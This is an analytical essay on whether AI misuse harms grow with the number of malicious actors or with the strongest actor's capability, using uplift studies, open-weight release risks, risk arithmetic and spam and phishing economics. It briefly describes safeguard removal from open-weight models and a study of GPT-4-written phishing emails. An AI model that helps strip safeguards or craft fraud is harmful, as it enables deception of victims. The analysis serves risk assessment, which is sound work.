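# Which AI harms grow with the number of actors and which with the most capable one

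## What are the two ways an AI harm can grow?

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, adds that the harm must go against the developer's intent. This definition excludes accidents and cases where an AI system itself pursues something harmful. Some misuse is already routine. Malicious actors use AI-generated content to deceive and defraud people, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. Other misuse, such as making a weapon that starts a pandemic, has so far appeared only in tests, forecasts and arguments.

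An AI harm can grow because more people become able to cause it, or because the people who were already most capable become able to do something worse. Both kinds of harm could get worse as AI improves and spreads.

An AI harm can grow because more people are able to cause it, or because the most capable group can do something worse than before. If a tool that writes convincing scam messages spreads from a thousand criminals to ten thousand, each still runs the same sort of fraud on the same sort of victim, for perhaps a few thousand dollars at a time, but total losses rise with the number of criminals. Harm grows the second way if a model is so good at biology that one well-funded team of specialists can make a pathogen that no team could have made before, even if the number of dangerous groups stays the same. Reducing the fraud therefore requires getting in the way of thousands of people,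 while even a single team is a concern for anyone trying to prevent the pathogen.

### Threat models and uplift

In this field, an actor is a person, group or state that might use an AI model to do harm. A threat model describes who could cause a particular harm, by what steps, and with what damage. For the scam tool, the steps would be finding victims, messaging them, continuing the conversation, and moving the money somewhere safe. For the pathogen, they would run from choosing an organism to producing and releasing it. The steps matter because AI may make one of them easy and leave the next as hard as before.

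Uplift is the extra ability to do harm that an actor gains from AI. Researchers measure it with controlled trials, comparing a group that does a task with the model to a similar group that does it without. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes a trial in which novices answered biosecurity questions. Those with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate as those with only internet search. The comparison group had the internet because real attackers have it too, and evaluators want to know what the model adds to the resources already available. A trial like this measures how well people answer questions, which is different from measuring their ability to make a weapon.

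Deciding how much uplift is too much is harder. Amazon's safety policy sets its threshold at "material uplift" for a non-expert who wants to make a weapon of mass destruction. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes the policy for never specifying what counts as material.

The same model also gives different actors different amounts of uplift. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the biological risks, lone actors gain mostly information and help with troubleshooting, but their lack of expertise and practical skill still holds them back. Even a large relative gain can leave them with little capability. States start from a high level, so their relative gain may be smaller, but a modest improvement may add more in absolute terms when a state can combine it with its own specialist staff, laboratories and data. A single uplift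 figure from one group of test subjects therefore cannot show whether a model mainly adds dangerous actors or mainly strengthens existing ones.

### Hosted and open-weight models

Who gets uplift from a model depends on how its developer distributes it. Users can reach a hosted model only through its developer's servers, so the developer can log or limit what they do, or cut them off. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, because its developer has published its weights, the numbers set during training. OpenAI sells access to hosted models but has also published the weights of others, including gpt-oss-120b.

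Publishing weights is a one-way step. As Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out, a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. Tse and colleagues work at Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and at the developer Z.AI, which itself publishes weights. They distinguish four tiers of people who might use such a model:

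- ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools and published tricks for getting round safeguards;
- skilled developers with a single machine, who can retrain a model in a small way;
- professional teams, who can retrain it fully;
- well-resourced actors, whose money, data and computing power compare with a developer's.

An open release gives all four access at once, and the developer can't choose among them. The largest open models need a lot of computing power to run and retrain, which at first favours actors with more resources. But a capable team can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model, and after that an ordinary user only has to download it.

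The distinction between hosted and open-weight models is less clear in practice than in the definitions. Some developers let customers retrain a hosted model, and Tse and colleagues note that customers can override its safeguards by doing so. Still, a developer can treat a stranger and a vetted laboratory differently only if the model is hosted, which is why the distinction comes up in nearly every dispute about misuse.

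### From amateurs to states

"Malicious actor" covers anyone from a teenager to an intelligence agency, so it helps to have a scale. The most widely used one has five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study of how outsiders might steal AI developers' techniques, uses the same definitions. The figures are rough upper limits for a single operation.

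| Level | People | Time | Budget | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations |
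| OC4: standard operations by leading institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | A handful of operations worldwide |

From the bottom of the scale to the top, headcount rises a thousandfold and budget a millionfold. The scale ranks operations rather than organisations, so the same state may run an OC5 operation against one target and OC4 operations against a hundred others. RAND estimates that the top nations can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year. Similarly, an experienced hacker's completely untargeted attacks count as OC1.

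RAND devised these levels to describe people who attack AI companies to steal their models. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the same scale to people who use AI to attack others. It fits cyberattacks reasonably well, since the skills are much the same, but it fits biology less well. A trained virologist working alone on a small budget would rank near the bottom of a scale built around hacking, yet might be more dangerous than most of the people ranked higher. RAND acknowledges that it combined funding, skill, manpower and infrastructure into a single scale to allow a rough comparison. Zhang prefers to describe an actor by six separate attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

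Suppose AI lets an OC1 amateur do what used to take an OC3 syndicate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter, describes this sort of change, in which one motivated person with AI might do what once required teams of experts. The change is dramatic for the amateur, but it only adds one more actor at a level that others had already reached, so it counts as growth in the number of actors. The limit of what anyone can do rises only when AI improves on the best that the strongest actors could manage without it.

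### The distinction in earlier work

Researchers have made this distinction before, though seldom as their main point. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) gives an early version. It argues that progress in AI would expand existing threats, because more actors could carry out a given attack, do so more often and find more targets worth attacking. Progress would also introduce new threats that no human could have carried out unaided, such as steering every drone in a large swarm.

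The 2018 report also connects the two. Attackers have usually had to choose between quantity and quality. Ordinary phishing (fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) goes out in bulk and rarely works, while spear phishing, which the attacker tailors to one victim, works better but takes skilled labour. If AI does the tailoring, attackers no longer have to choose, and the same advance produces both more attacks and better ones.

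In the Google DeepMind paper, Shah and colleagues include both kinds of growth in a list of ways AI could weaken society's defences against deliberate harm. They warn that the "pool of individuals" able to cause severe harm could greatly expand. Under a separate heading, on automation, they observe that a person can use one car as a weapon today and may be able to use a fleet of them in future, which would increase what each attacker can do without increasing the number of attackers.

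Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) separate the two more explicitly in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*. They argue that we can learn little about the danger of a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, from its test scores unless we also ask who would adopt it and what damage would follow. Their list of factors that determine the damage includes the "threat actor profile" and, separately, a "broadened attacker base". The first covers who adopts the technology, since the damage will be larger if it appeals to an attacker who is both extremely capable and intent on great harm. The second covers newcomers, who can now attempt attacks that used to require expertise. They list novelty, meaning that the technology makes new kinds of attack possible, as another factor.

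Their worked example is phishing. Writing the email is a small part of a phishing operation, which also requires infrastructure and know-how. An AI that writes emails therefore need not create many new attackers, even if many people use it. They made this judgement in January 2025, and it covered only the writing of messages. AI that can run more of the operation would change the premise.

Murray and colleagues divide uplift in a similar way. "Volume uplift" is an increase in the number of attacks, "efficacy uplift" is a higher chance that an attack succeeds, and "target uplift" is the ability to attack larger and better-defended victims.

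The distinction also appears in AI developers' safety policies, which set out what would make them restrict a model. Zhang collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve of these policies, as they stood in April 2026. Anthropic's policy has a lower threshold for helping people with "basic technical backgrounds" and an upper one for helping "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" with novel weapons. The lower threshold is about how many people could do what experts already can, and the upper one is about extending what experts can do. OpenAI's policy also mentions both novices and experts. The policies differ in how much detail they give. Magic, a small developer, specifies an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing power. Other policies refer to "well-resourced" actors without specifying the resources, and those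 of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia don't describe an attacker.

### A first sorting

The simplest way to apply the distinction is to sort harms by type. Spam and fraud consist of many small acts, so the total harm should grow with the number of people committing them. The danger from bioweapons and major cyberattacks should instead grow with what the most capable actors can do, because the attacks that matter most seem to require rare skill.

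This is a hypothesis that evidence could contradict. If it is right, fraud should rise as AI tools reach more criminals, even if the tools stop improving. Giving a mediocre biology assistant to a million more amateurs should add little to the risk of a pandemic, and serious cyberattacks should come from a few strong groups. Two categories may also be too few, and harms may need to be divided into volume harms, single-event harms (where one success among many attempts is enough) and ceiling harms (which only the most capable actor can cause).

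Many policy decisions depend on whether this way of sorting harms is correct, including who may use the best models. Several developers now offer some form of trusted access, in which only users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked can use a more capable or less restricted model. If fraud grows with the number of actors, giving a powerful model to a few hundred vetted organisations hardly affects it, and the cheap model that everybody uses is the greater concern. If the danger from bioweapons grows with the abilities of the most capable actor, those few hundred organisations deserve the closest attention, since one expert team among them could be enough to cause the harm.

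Imperfect monitoring is also more useful against harms that grow with the number of actors. A developer that stops nine frauds in ten has prevented most of the damage. The same success rate may do little to reduce the damage from pandemic weapons, because a single missed case could cause most of it.

The distinction would matter most for decisions about publishing model weights. Suppose a developer releases an open-weight model that is clearly weaker than the best hosted ones. It may be good enough for fraud, and every fraudster can now get it. A state weapons programme that already has something better gains little from it. If the gravest dangers depend on the most capable actor, the release adds to fraud but leaves those dangers roughly unchanged. But if the danger from bioweapons depends on how many novices can get as far as a trained expert, the same release could be the most dangerous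 of all, because it reaches every novice and the developer cannot take it back.

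## How does total harm change when actors are added or the strongest one improves?

A mediocre model used by a million people could be more or less dangerous than an excellent one used by ten, depending on how the harms from separate acts of misuse combine. The arithmetic is simple, but the result is different for fraud than for a pandemic weapon.

### The four-factor equation

Quantitative models of misuse usually start by multiplying. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, estimate the harm to expect in a year from one type of attack as:

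expected harm = number of actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

Murray and colleagues separate the first two factors, the number of attackers and the number of attacks each one makes, because AI can affect them for different reasons. It can attract more people to a crime by making it easier or more lucrative, and automation can let each person attack more often. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) instead combines the two factors into a single count of attacks when comparing AI companies' safety policies.

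When an attack has several steps that must all work, its chance of success is the product of the chances of each step. A scheme with five steps that each work half the time succeeds about 3% of the time. AI that makes one of those steps certain doubles this to about 6%. But if one step works only 1% of the time, help with the other four can't raise the scheme's chance of success above 1%.

Suppose 10,000 fraudsters each approach 100 victims a year, succeed with 1% of them and take $2,000 each time. That makes 10,000 successful frauds and $20 million in losses a year. Now suppose ten groups each attempt one act of sabotage a year, also with a 1% chance of success, and each success costs $200 million. The expected loss is also $20 million a year. But the fraud would cost close to $20 million every year, while the sabotage would cost nothing in about nine years out of ten and $200 million or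 more in the rest.

Doubling any of the four factors doubles the expected harm, so whether numbers or skill matter more depends on which factors AI changes and by how much. When Murray and colleagues applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack in a companion paper, all four factors contributed to the increase and none was the main cause.

The equation also gives wrong answers if you multiply averages taken across very different actors. Suppose 100 professionals each make ten attempts a year, with a 20% chance of success and $1 million in damage per success. They cause $200 million of harm. Then 10,000 amateurs join them, each also making ten attempts, but with a 0.1% chance of success and $10,000 in damage per success. The number of actors grows about a hundredfold, but the amateurs add only $1 million of harm, or half a percent. Multiplying the new number of actors by ten attempts, the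 average chance of success and the average damage gives about $6 million, when the true total is $201 million. It is safer to calculate the harm for each kind of actor separately and then add the results.

Anterola and colleagues point out that if AI systems run attacks by themselves at machine speed, the number of attacks may depend on what the AI can do rather than on how many attackers there are. One well-equipped group could then do damage that used to take thousands of criminals.

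### Sums, best shots and weakest links

Economists faced a similar problem with public goods, such as flood defences, which benefit everybody, whoever pays for them. In 1983 Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways individual contributions can produce a total. In the ordinary case, summation, the community gets the sum of its members' contributions. Under a weakest-link rule, it gets only the smallest contribution. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, wrote this as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is person i's contribution. Under a best-shot rule, the community gets only the largest contribution, X = max xᵢ.

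Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates the three cases with the defence of a city. If the strength of the wall depends on the combined work of its builders, their efforts add up. If the wall varies in height and the enemy can come over at the lowest point, only the height at that point matters. If the city has several walls, only the highest one matters.

The same rules apply to harms. Total fraud losses are the sum of the losses each actor causes. If almost no one has the skill to cause a harm, it depends on the maximum, meaning the most skilled actor who wants to cause it. The minimum applies mostly to defence. In *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests*, Chowdhury and Topolyan (2016) analyse contests in which the attackers follow the best-shot rule (the maximum) and the defenders the weakest-link rule (the minimum). For example, when terrorists attack a country, one successful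 attack is enough for them to achieve their purpose and for the security services to lose. The rules swap when the security services search for the terrorists, because only one agency then needs to uncover a plot.

In Chowdhury and Topolyan's model, only one attacker makes any effort, because the others benefit from its success too, so extra attackers add nothing. This result requires the attackers to share the prize, which might hold for groups with a common cause but doesn't hold for fraudsters, who keep what they steal.

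The weakest link among AI models is the least protected one that is capable enough for the task. If four companies' models refuse to help with something dangerous and a fifth company's equally capable model agrees, a determined actor will use the fifth. Google DeepMind and Anthropic acknowledge this. Anterola and colleagues quote Google DeepMind as saying that its framework protects society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection", and Anthropic as describing safety as "a collective action problem".

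Varian shows that a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as more people take part, provided that effort is more burdensome for some of them than for others. A larger group is more likely to include someone who makes little effort. By the same reasoning, each additional developer of a highly capable model raises the chance that at least one has poor safeguards. Open-weight models are the extreme case, since users can remove their safeguards. Because an open release also makes the model available to every kind of actor, Tse and colleagues think developers may need to set lower capability thresholds for open-weight models than for hosted ones, so that precautions start earlier.

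The weakest-link rule doesn't apply to a model that can't do the task, however bad its safeguards are. And many people who would misuse a convenient chatbot won't look for a less protected one, so a single company's safeguards can still reduce casual misuse. Anterola and colleagues multiply the expected harm by an exposure factor rather than taking a strict minimum. The factor is 1 for a hosted model that the general public can use, lower for restricted access, and potentially higher for open weights. They chose these values without measuring them.

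### When one success is enough

If many people could each cause a catastrophe and a single success would be enough, the risk depends on the chance that at least one of them succeeds. Neither a sum nor a maximum describes this case, because the damage isn't a total of many small amounts and the most capable person matters no more than anyone else who could succeed.

Suppose each of N people has the same small chance, p, of causing the catastrophe in a given year. This p combines the chance that the person tries with the chance that the attempt works. If they act independently, the chance that none of them causes it is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

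For illustration, let p be one in 10 million per person per year. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) reports that Cooper used this value in an earlier model of bioterrorism. The value is assumed, not measured, so the results below show how the formula behaves and are not forecasts.

| People able to do it | Expected successes per year | Chance of at least one in a year |
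|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10 million | 1 | 63% |
| 100 million | 10 | More than 99.9% |

Catastrophic harm can therefore depend on the number of people, even if none of them is exceptional. While the risk is low, it grows almost in proportion to that number, as fraud does. It levels off as a first success becomes nearly certain. Cutting the number from ten million to one million reduces the chance of a success from 63% to 9.5%, but cutting it from a hundred million to ten million still leaves a 63% chance. Extra years have the same effect as extra people, so a million people over ten years also produce a 63% chance.

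Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), explores this danger through a thought experiment called "easy nukes". A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines a world where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Hardly anyone would want to, but among billions of people a few would, whether from hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity. Bostrom calls actors who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it the "apocalyptic residual", and the danger depends on how many of them have the means.

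In Bostrom's scenarios, catastrophic harm can add up across many attackers or come from a single team. With "easy nukes", each attacker destroys a city or so, and civilisation collapses because hundreds of people do it. In "moderately easy bio-doom", five semi-skilled people need a year to make a pathogen that can kill billions when released at a single point. Bostrom expects that civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years in that scenario. If the same team could make only one small, bulky nuclear device in that year, he thinks most cities might survive.

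Bostrom separates these cases from those in which powerful states have strong incentives to strike first and those in which a great many actors each do slight damage, as with global warming. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is pushing the world towards easy nukes and warns against relying too much on governance to deal with the threat.

Sotos applies similar reasoning to how long a technological civilisation can last. Let E be the number of individuals, groups or states able to end the civilisation, and P the chance per year that each one will do so. The chance of surviving y years is then (1 − P)^(E × y), and half of such civilisations would end within about 0.7 / (E × P) years.

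Sotos puts E at about two today, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia, but biotechnology could make it much larger. To estimate roughly how many people might have the skills, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and found almost 180,000 people who had written at least five publications on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If a discovery gave a million people the means to end civilisation, and each had a one-in-a-billion chance per year of doing so, the median survival time would be about 700 years, or about seven years if the chance were one in 10 million.

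Only the product of E and P matters, so if a thousand times as many people are able to do it, each must be a thousand times less likely to do it for the risk to stay the same. Sotos suspects that human nature may not allow P to be as low as the larger values of E would require. But E counts only those who can both obtain the weapon and deliver it on a sufficient scale. Designs for nuclear weapons are fairly well known, yet E for nuclear weapons has stayed at about two. An AI model that explains how to make a weapon might likewise add nobody to E if people still can't get the materials or deliver the weapon.

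### How numbers raise the peak

Adding actors can increase a harm that only the strongest actor can cause, because the best of 10,000 people is likely to be more capable than the best of 100. How much more capable depends on how ability varies from person to person.

Suppose each actor's ability is a random draw from an exponential distribution, in which most actors have little ability and very high ability is extremely rare. The expected ability of the best of N actors is the average multiplied by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N. This is about 5.2 times the average with 100 actors and about 9.8 times with 10,000, so having a hundred times as many actors slightly less than doubles the expected ability of the best one.

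The result is different for a power law, where the chance of exceeding a value x falls in proportion to x^(−α). If α is above 1, the expected largest of N draws grows roughly as N^(1/α). A smaller α makes extreme values more common. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, a survey, lists wars, earthquakes and personal fortunes among the things whose sizes appear to follow a power law.

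| Distribution | Growth in the expected largest value, from 100 draws to 10,000 | Expected largest value as a share of the expected total, with 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.9 times | 0.1% |
| Power law, α = 2 | 10 times | 0.9% |
| Power law, α = 1.5 | 22 times | 4% |
| Power law, α = 1.1 | 66 times | 41% |

It's hard to know which row is closest to the truth because the ability to do harm has no agreed unit. The rows still let us compare spreading a tool with improving it. A tool that doubles everyone's ability also doubles that of the most capable actor. Achieving the same increase at the top just by adding actors would mean going from 100 actors to about 18,000 if ability is exponentially distributed, but only to about 400 if it follows a power law with α = 2.

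All of this assumes that newcomers resemble the existing actors. A cheap tool may attract mainly amateurs who are all far less capable than the existing leaders, in which case the peak capability does not change. A release that reaches thousands of trained specialists for the first time is more likely to raise it.

Heavy tails also matter for harms that look like simple sums. The last column of the table also applies to the losses from 10,000 separate frauds. If the losses are exponential, the largest fraud accounts for about a thousandth of the total and needs no special attention. If they follow a power law with α = 1.1, the largest should account for roughly two-fifths. Total losses in a given year would then depend heavily on whether one enormous fraud occurred, and a run of quiet years would not reliably predict the next year's losses. Murray and colleagues accept that their method probably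 underestimates the total risk when damage has a tail like this, and they recommend modelling the extreme cases separately.

### Volume, single-event and ceiling harms

We can use this arithmetic to sort threats into three kinds. A threat is a volume harm if one success wouldn't be a catastrophe and the total comes from many modest acts. If one success would be a catastrophe, the classification depends on an estimate of how many actors could succeed with the AI available to them. The threat is a single-event harm if many could, and a ceiling harm if only a handful could or nobody can yet.

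| Class | What sets the harm | Effect of more ordinary actors | Effect of improving only the strongest actor | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume harm | The sum over all actors | Rises with their number | Usually small | Romance scams |
| Single-event harm | The chance of at least one success | Rises with the number able and willing, then levels off | Usually small | Releasing a known pathogen, if many people could make it |
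| Ceiling harm | The ability of the best actor | None, unless one of them outdoes the best | Potentially large and sudden | Creating a pathogen worse than any that exists |

A threat can change from a ceiling harm to a single-event harm as AI improves. Suppose 10,000 actors have exponentially distributed abilities with an average of 1, and a certain attack needs an ability of 10. On average, 0.45 actors can carry it out, so the threat depends mainly on whether the most capable actor reaches 10. If AI doubles everyone's ability, about 67 actors can carry it out, and the main concern becomes how many of them are willing. Doubling the number of actors instead would raise the average to only 0.9. Better models can therefore cause this change much faster than wider access to the old ones can.

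These calculations treat the actors as independent, which they often aren't. Suppose there is an even chance that p is zero, because everyone relies on a method that turns out not to work, and an even chance that it is two in 10 million. The average is still one in 10 million, but with ten million people, the chance of at least one success is now 43% rather than 63%, since they may all fail together. Imitation has the opposite effect. Bostrom suggests that after one attack with an easy nuke, the idea would be on everybody's mind. Volume harms aren't always independent either, because scammers competing for the same victims don't each add the same amount.

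Intent may change too. Most of a million new chatbot users would be harmless, so their average p is probably far lower than that of the few people who were already looking for a weapon. At the other extreme, Sotos considers someone who acquires the means to end civilisation specifically in order to use them. That person's P is 1, and everybody else's restraint no longer matters. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) describes pressures that could weaken or strengthen intent. Terrorist groups with close ties to a local population have reason to avoid indiscriminate slaughter, because they could lose recruits and support. But wars also produce more radicalised people with operational experience. The technology could also affect intent, since more people may attempt an attack once it is more likely to work. Murray and colleagues mention this connection but leave it out of their model.

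The test also assumes that defenders don't respond. Varian models a contest between one attacker and one defender in which the result depends on each side's costs and potential gains. If the defender has more to gain relative to its costs, it does just enough to make the attacker give up. If the attacker has more to gain relative to its costs, it keeps attacking and the defender has to do everything possible. AI can help either side, so estimates that count only its help to attackers, such as Anterola and colleagues' estimate of cyber harm, are likely to be too high.

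How much a response helps also depends on timing. In Sotos's model, a good defence lowers E because an attack that a vaccine can stop no longer ends civilisation. But unless people are vaccinated in advance, someone has to detect the pathogen, develop the vaccine and perhaps make billions of doses before the disease takes hold. A single-event harm may be catastrophic the first time it succeeds, whereas banks can study the first thousand cases of a new fraud and block many of the next ten thousand.

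## Do spam, fraud and abusive images grow with the number of people using AI?

The harm from fraud and spam may grow more slowly than the number of people responsible for it. A new fraudster may only rob people whom other fraudsters would have robbed anyway, and a few large operations may do most of the damage. Researchers found signs of both between 2008 and 2012, and AI has since changed some, but not all, of the costs they studied. Sexualised deepfakes are different because the people who make them aren't competing for anything.

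### What a spam campaign earns

Spam is so cheap to send that it can be profitable even if almost nobody responds. In the 2000s, companies that advertised by post paid $250 to $1,000 per thousand letters and got a response from about 2% of recipients. Spammers could get a million emails delivered for just under $80.

Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) wanted to find out how many people buy things advertised in spam. For their paper *Spamalytics*, they infiltrated Storm, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely). They altered some of the spam Storm was already sending so that its links led to harmless copies of the spammers' websites. The copies recorded when a visitor tried to buy something but collected no names or card numbers.

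Over 26 days, a botnet sent almost 350 million emails for an online pharmacy, which led to 28 attempted purchases, or one for every 12.5 million emails. The purchases would have brought in $2,731.88. Kanich and colleagues had access to only about 1.5% of the botnet, so they estimated that the whole campaign brought in around $7,000 a day, and that it would bring in about $3.5 million a year if it ran without a break.

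That is about $8 in sales per million emails. The spammer probably kept half as commission, or $4, so anyone who hired a spam service at the going rate of $80 per million would have lost money. Kanich and colleagues suspect that the campaign was profitable only because Storm's owners ran it themselves, for roughly the cost of two or three good programmers. If they are right, newcomers who had to pay someone else for delivery couldn't compete with teams that did everything themselves. They warn against assuming the same rates elsewhere, since they studied a single campaign.

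Writing the emails was a trivial part of a spammer's costs, so an AI that writes them for free saves very little. Storm's software could already generate a different version of each message to get past filters. Other defences didn't depend on the wording. Mail servers could reject any message from an address on a blocklist of spam senders, and 81% of the roughly 41,000 hijacked computers that reported back on their deliveries appeared on one widely used list. Those added only after they started spamming were typically listed within an hour and a half.

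### The labour of answering replies

Many frauds need a conversation, which takes much more effort than an email. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research distinguishes scalable attacks, which take about the same effort however many people they reach, from targeted attacks, which take effort for every victim. Because scalable attacks reach far more people, a targeted attacker can make up the difference only by picking victims who are worth much more than average, which requires a way to identify them.

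Advance-fee fraud, in which the victim pays a fee to release a fortune that doesn't exist, is only partly scalable. The first email is scalable, but someone has to answer every reply and may spend weeks on a person who never pays. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) uses this to explain why scammers tell stories that most people find ridiculous. A far-fetched story puts off sceptics before they take up any of the scammer's time, and the few people who still reply are the most likely to pay.

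Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a scammer sends a million emails and each victim who pays loses $2,000.

| | Believable story | Far-fetched story |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 1,000 | 100 |
| Victims who pay | 10 | 8 |
| Profit if each conversation costs $30 | −$10,000 | $13,000 |
| Profit if each conversation costs $1 | $19,000 | $15,900 |

When people hold the conversations, only the far-fetched story makes money. If AI cuts the cost of a conversation to $1, the believable story becomes the better choice, and the same scammer robs ten people instead of eight. Campaigns that weren't worth running before would also become profitable. Fraud could therefore increase even if the number of fraudsters stayed the same.

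Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, argues that criminals who attack internet users for money need either costs that grow more slowly than the number of people they attack or a cheap way to find the right victims. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of a bank customer whose dog's name would open the account. Finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth, so the attack doesn't happen on a large scale, even though it would work on some people. Software that could search a million social media profiles for pennies each might change that.

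### Competition for the same victims

If AI brought in many more fraudsters, total losses would grow in proportion only if each of them found new victims. Herley and Florêncio (2008) argue in *A Profitless Endeavor* that phishers don't. They treat phishing as a tragedy of the commons, like an open fishing ground where each extra boat reduces everyone's catch.

In their model, X is the pool of money that phishers could steal, E is the total effort of all phishers, and H is the amount they steal per year. The pool refills at a rate f(X), as people open accounts and earn money. It is stable when

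f(X) = m × H(X, E)

The factor m is at least 1, because a victim who loses one dollar may guard the others more carefully. More effort shrinks the pool, so the amount phishers can keep stealing each year rises with effort at first, peaks and then falls. A single crime boss controlling all phishing would stop adding effort at or before the peak, but independent phishers keep joining as long as the average phisher earns more than he would in another job.

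In a hypothetical example, the average phisher steals $100,000 a year when there are few others, and $1 less for each one who joins. If the other jobs open to these people pay $30,000, newcomers stop arriving when there are 70,000 phishers, who steal $2.1 billion a year in total. A new tool then makes phishing so easy that people whose other options pay only $10,000 can do it. The number of phishers grows to 90,000, but the total they steal falls to $900 million.

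The total can also rise. If other jobs had paid $80,000 at the start, there would have been only 20,000 phishers, and a drop in that pay to $60,000 would have raised the total from $1.6 billion to $2.4 billion. Herley and Florêncio thought phishing in 2008 was well past its peak, because one survey had found that two-thirds of people had already received phishing emails.

AI could also enlarge the pool by fooling people who would have spotted a clumsier message or by reaching speakers of languages that the scammers don't know. Suppose it doubles what the average phisher takes at any given headcount. With other jobs still paying $30,000, there would be 85,000 phishers stealing $2.55 billion. Total theft would rise by only about a fifth, because newcomers would reduce the average take. I expect real fraud to be less tidy, but this example is a good reason to doubt that losses simply follow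 the number of fraudsters.

Loss statistics can't settle the question, because nobody counts the fraudsters. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues cite an estimate that the authorities catch fewer than 0.05% of the people behind romance scams. The loss totals are also unreliable. Herley and Florêncio describe a US survey of identity theft that put national losses at $15.6 billion. The estimate would have been $27.9 billion if the researchers had not excluded one respondent's doubtful claim to have lost $485,000. Herley and Florêncio's own figure for phishing in the United States was $61 million a year, about a fiftieth of a widely quoted estimate, and they said it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. Official totals based on victims' complaints can rise just because more victims complain. Even a real increase in losses could come from more criminals, busier criminals or a few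 very large thefts.

Phishing also reduces trust in email and online shopping, which Herley and Florêncio thought mattered more than the stolen money. Competition between phishers doesn't limit that damage, because ten phishers competing for one victim's savings still fill other people's inboxes.

### Spam from a few sources

In November 2008, two internet providers cut off McColo, a hosting company whose servers controlled six major botnets. Spamhaus, which tracks spam, saw attempts to deliver spam fall by about 60% worldwide. Other reported drops ranged from 5% to 90%, and Spamhaus thought the low figures probably came from places that measured spam after blocklists had removed much of it. When McColo got a connection back through another provider, its botnets resumed sending spam until that provider cut it off a few hours later. A handful of operators controlled the botnets' hijacked computers,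 which were spread around the world.

The drop was temporary because the spammers found other ways to send, but ways to take payment were harder to replace. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced spam from the email to the sale, buying goods from the advertised shops to see who handled the money. According to Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011), three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis, processed the payments for 95% of spam that advertised products. Spammers rarely changed banks because switching was expensive. Virus Bulletin still doubted that closing the three banks would end spam, given how often spammers had recovered from earlier setbacks.

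If six botnets send most of the world's spam, doubling the number of small spammers barely changes the total, while one large operator doubling its output changes it a lot. The same could be true of AI-assisted fraud if a few syndicates, or a few sellers of criminal tools, account for most of it. Limits on how much each account can use a model would then matter more than the number of accounts.

### How much better AI makes phishing

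AI can raise the success rate of each message as well as the number of messages. An early test, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), compared emails written by GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, with emails that people designed using a set of rules called the V-Triad. Between 19% and 28% of recipients clicked on a link in the control emails, compared with 30–44% for GPT-4's emails, 69–79% for the human-designed ones, and 43–81% for emails made by combining GPT-4 with the V-Triad. GPT-4 on its own multiplied the control rate by about 1.6 but did much worse than people using the rules. Models have improved greatly since then, so this gap is weak evidence about how today's models would perform.

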